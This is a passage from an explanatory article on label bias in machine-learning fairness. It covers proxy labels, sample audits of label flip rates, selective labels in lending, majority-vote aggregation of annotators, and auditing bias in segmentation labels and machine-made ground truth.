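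An unbiased proxy can be used to check whether a score means the same thing in every group, but the conclusion depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of the true label. If the score fails the check on an effect, it also fails on the true label. Passing is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a difference between groups. If the score passes on a cause, it also passes on the true label, but failing is weaker evidence. Both conclusions assume that features influence the later variable only through the earlier one.

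Mhasawade and colleagues also used the synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. A model that predicted spending without using race was miscalibrated, because white patients cost more than their scores implied relative to other patients with the same score. Adding race as an input corrected this at the 55th percentile, where the hospital starts to consider patients for the programme, but widened the racial gap in chronic conditions at equal scores. A developer who looked only at spending would have counted the change as an improvement.

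This conclusion depends on treating chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy, which is doubtful because illnesses can go undiagnosed. The method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to identify a biased proxy without one.

Comparing candidate labels can at least show that they disagree. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares them using AEq, a statistic based on how easily a model learns each group. AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients among those with the highest predicted total costs, but did not differ significantly among those with the most predicted chronic conditions. This result favours chronic conditions as the label only if one expects high-risk patients of both races to be similar, which is itself an assumption about the true labels.

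### Checking a sample

The most direct way to learn a flip rate is to establish the true labels of a random sample. To estimate a rate of 0.3 to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

truly qualified people in B. This is more than the example contains, so imagine a larger lender with the same proportions. The auditor doesn't know in advance who is qualified. If half of B is, finding 323 such people takes about 646 checks, and A needs a sample of its own.

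If the lender is sure that B's recorded positives are all correct, the auditor can save effort by checking only the recorded negatives. About 273 checks would estimate the share of these that are wrong (23%) to within 5 points, which puts the flip rate between 25% and 34%. A less precise estimate may be enough to decide whether the equalised-odds repair helps, because the lender only needs to know whether the flip rate is above or below 19.5%. A sample of 100 qualified people gives a range of 21% to 39%, which is entirely above 19.5%.

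If label errors depend on features, a single error rate for each group is not enough. In the district example, an accurate estimate of 30% for the whole group would hide district rates of 75% and zero, so the auditor would need a separate sample for each district. If the lender has also randomly flipped labels for privacy, the auditor must first correct for those flips.

Checking labels may still be a better use of effort than gathering more of them. In experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping labels in the disadvantaged group's training data damaged fairness considerably more than removing members of that group did.

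Lenders also lack outcomes for the applicants they reject. Suppose a bank lends to 100 of 200 applicants and 80 repay. The share of all 200 who would repay could be anything from 40% to 90%. To narrow this range, the bank can assume that among applicants with the same recorded features, approval was unrelated to the chance of repayment. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The bank could make it true by approving some applicants by lottery, but some of those loans would go bad.

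Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that if outcomes are missing at random, the data determine the best available trade-offs between accuracy in each group and fairness. Without that assumption, the data are sometimes still enough to prove that the current rule can be improved. In those cases, Liu and colleagues construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their draft of October 2026 contains no application to real data. It also assumes that the outcomes the bank sees are correct, so it does not address wrong labels.

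### Several annotators, and audits without a second label

Some judgements, such as whether a post is offensive, may have no later outcome to check the label against, so organisations ask several people to label the same case. Suppose 11 annotators independently assess each qualified person in B. If each annotator is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 8% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 75% of the time.

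*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority voting recovers the true gap between groups as the crowd grows, provided good annotators outweigh bad ones. If the good ones are right at least 80% of the time and everyone else might always be wrong, the good ones must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd. Weighting each vote by the annotator's reliability works under much milder conditions, but estimating reliability normally requires some true labels.

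Combining labels by majority vote can amplify a bias that a small crowd of annotators shares. Suppose each annotator has a 55% chance of calling a borderline applicant qualified if the applicant is from group A, and a 45% chance if the applicant is from group B. A single annotator produces a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups, while a majority vote of 11 annotators produces a gap of 27 points. Singer and colleagues therefore add a step that enforces demographic parity on the combined labels. This step suits a "we're all equal" worldview but doesn't reveal the true labels. All these results also assume that the votes are independent. If the 11 annotators rely on the same misleading file, adding more annotators who use it helps little.

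*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) audits for label bias without a second label. In segmentation, annotators mark which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour or a face. The audit adapts confident learning, the method for finding suspicious labels described earlier. It trains a model on some of the images, applies it to the rest, and counts the pixels in each group where the model's confident prediction differs from the annotator's label.

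In one test, the researchers shrank the outlines in a chosen share of the images of women but in none of the images of men. With half of the women's images altered, the rate of suspected errors rose from 3.1% to 15.0% for women and stayed around 3% for men. The audit also identified the direction of the error. The ordinary fairness measure, the performance gap calculated on the altered outlines, did much worse. It fell from 11.4 points to 10.0 when the altered share rose from 50% to 75%, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

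The audit worked less well when all of the women's images were labelled wrongly, because the model had learned the error. It can also flag labels as biased when the images are just harder to label. On photographs of skin lesions with no added errors, it flagged 13.9% of the labelling as suspect for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin, and Parikh and colleagues can't separate the effect of bad outlines from that of harder images. In the two-group example, with a separate model for each group, this kind of audit would flag the same 15 people whether their labels were right or wrong.

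Knowing which group had the better labels made a large difference in these experiments. With every woman's image altered, ordinary training left a true gap of 21.0 points. A method that applies one group's style of outlining to everyone reduced the gap to 8.9 points when the researchers specified the men's style, but only to 16.1 when the choice of group was inferred from the training loss.

### When the verifiers are wrong too

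A verified sample is only as accurate as the people or instruments that verify it. Suppose the verifiers share some of the original assessors' prejudice and confirm 10 of the 15 wrong labels in B. They find 40 qualified people in B, of whom 5 have a wrong label, and report a flip rate of 12.5% instead of 30%. This is below the dividing line of 19.5%, so the lender would conclude that the equalised-odds repair helps, when it creates a 23-point gap. If the verifiers confirm all 15, they report no wrong labels in B. A larger sample would not correct these errors, and would make the lender more confident in the wrong figure.

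Verifiers' errors that don't favour a group also distort the estimate, but in the other direction. If the verifiers misjudge a random 10% of people in each group, the measured flip rate is 37% in B instead of 30%, and 10% in A instead of zero. This happens because some of the people they call qualified are not, so those people's correct negative labels look like errors.

Testing a model against machine-made labels can also overstate its accuracy and distort comparisons between groups. *False Confidence* (2026) examines a model that outlines the bones of the neck in MRI scans. Experts labelled some of the scans, and a model trained on those labels labelled the rest. A new model trained on the same expert labels tends to produce outlines closer to the older model's than to the experts'. Scoring it against the machine-made labels overstated its performance by about 8 points on Dice, a standard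 measure of overlap. It also made results within each group look more uniform than they were, which can make a negligible difference between groups statistically significant and reverse the conclusion about fairness. The evidence comes from one institution and one type of model.

The paper urges researchers to report whether experts or machines made the labels behind every fairness claim, and to give the size of a disparity as well as its significance. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, similarly asks those who publish a data set to describe who chose the labels and how they produced them. Publishers should also identify the labels most at risk of bias, including those that depend on one person's discretion and those used as proxies, such as cost for health need.
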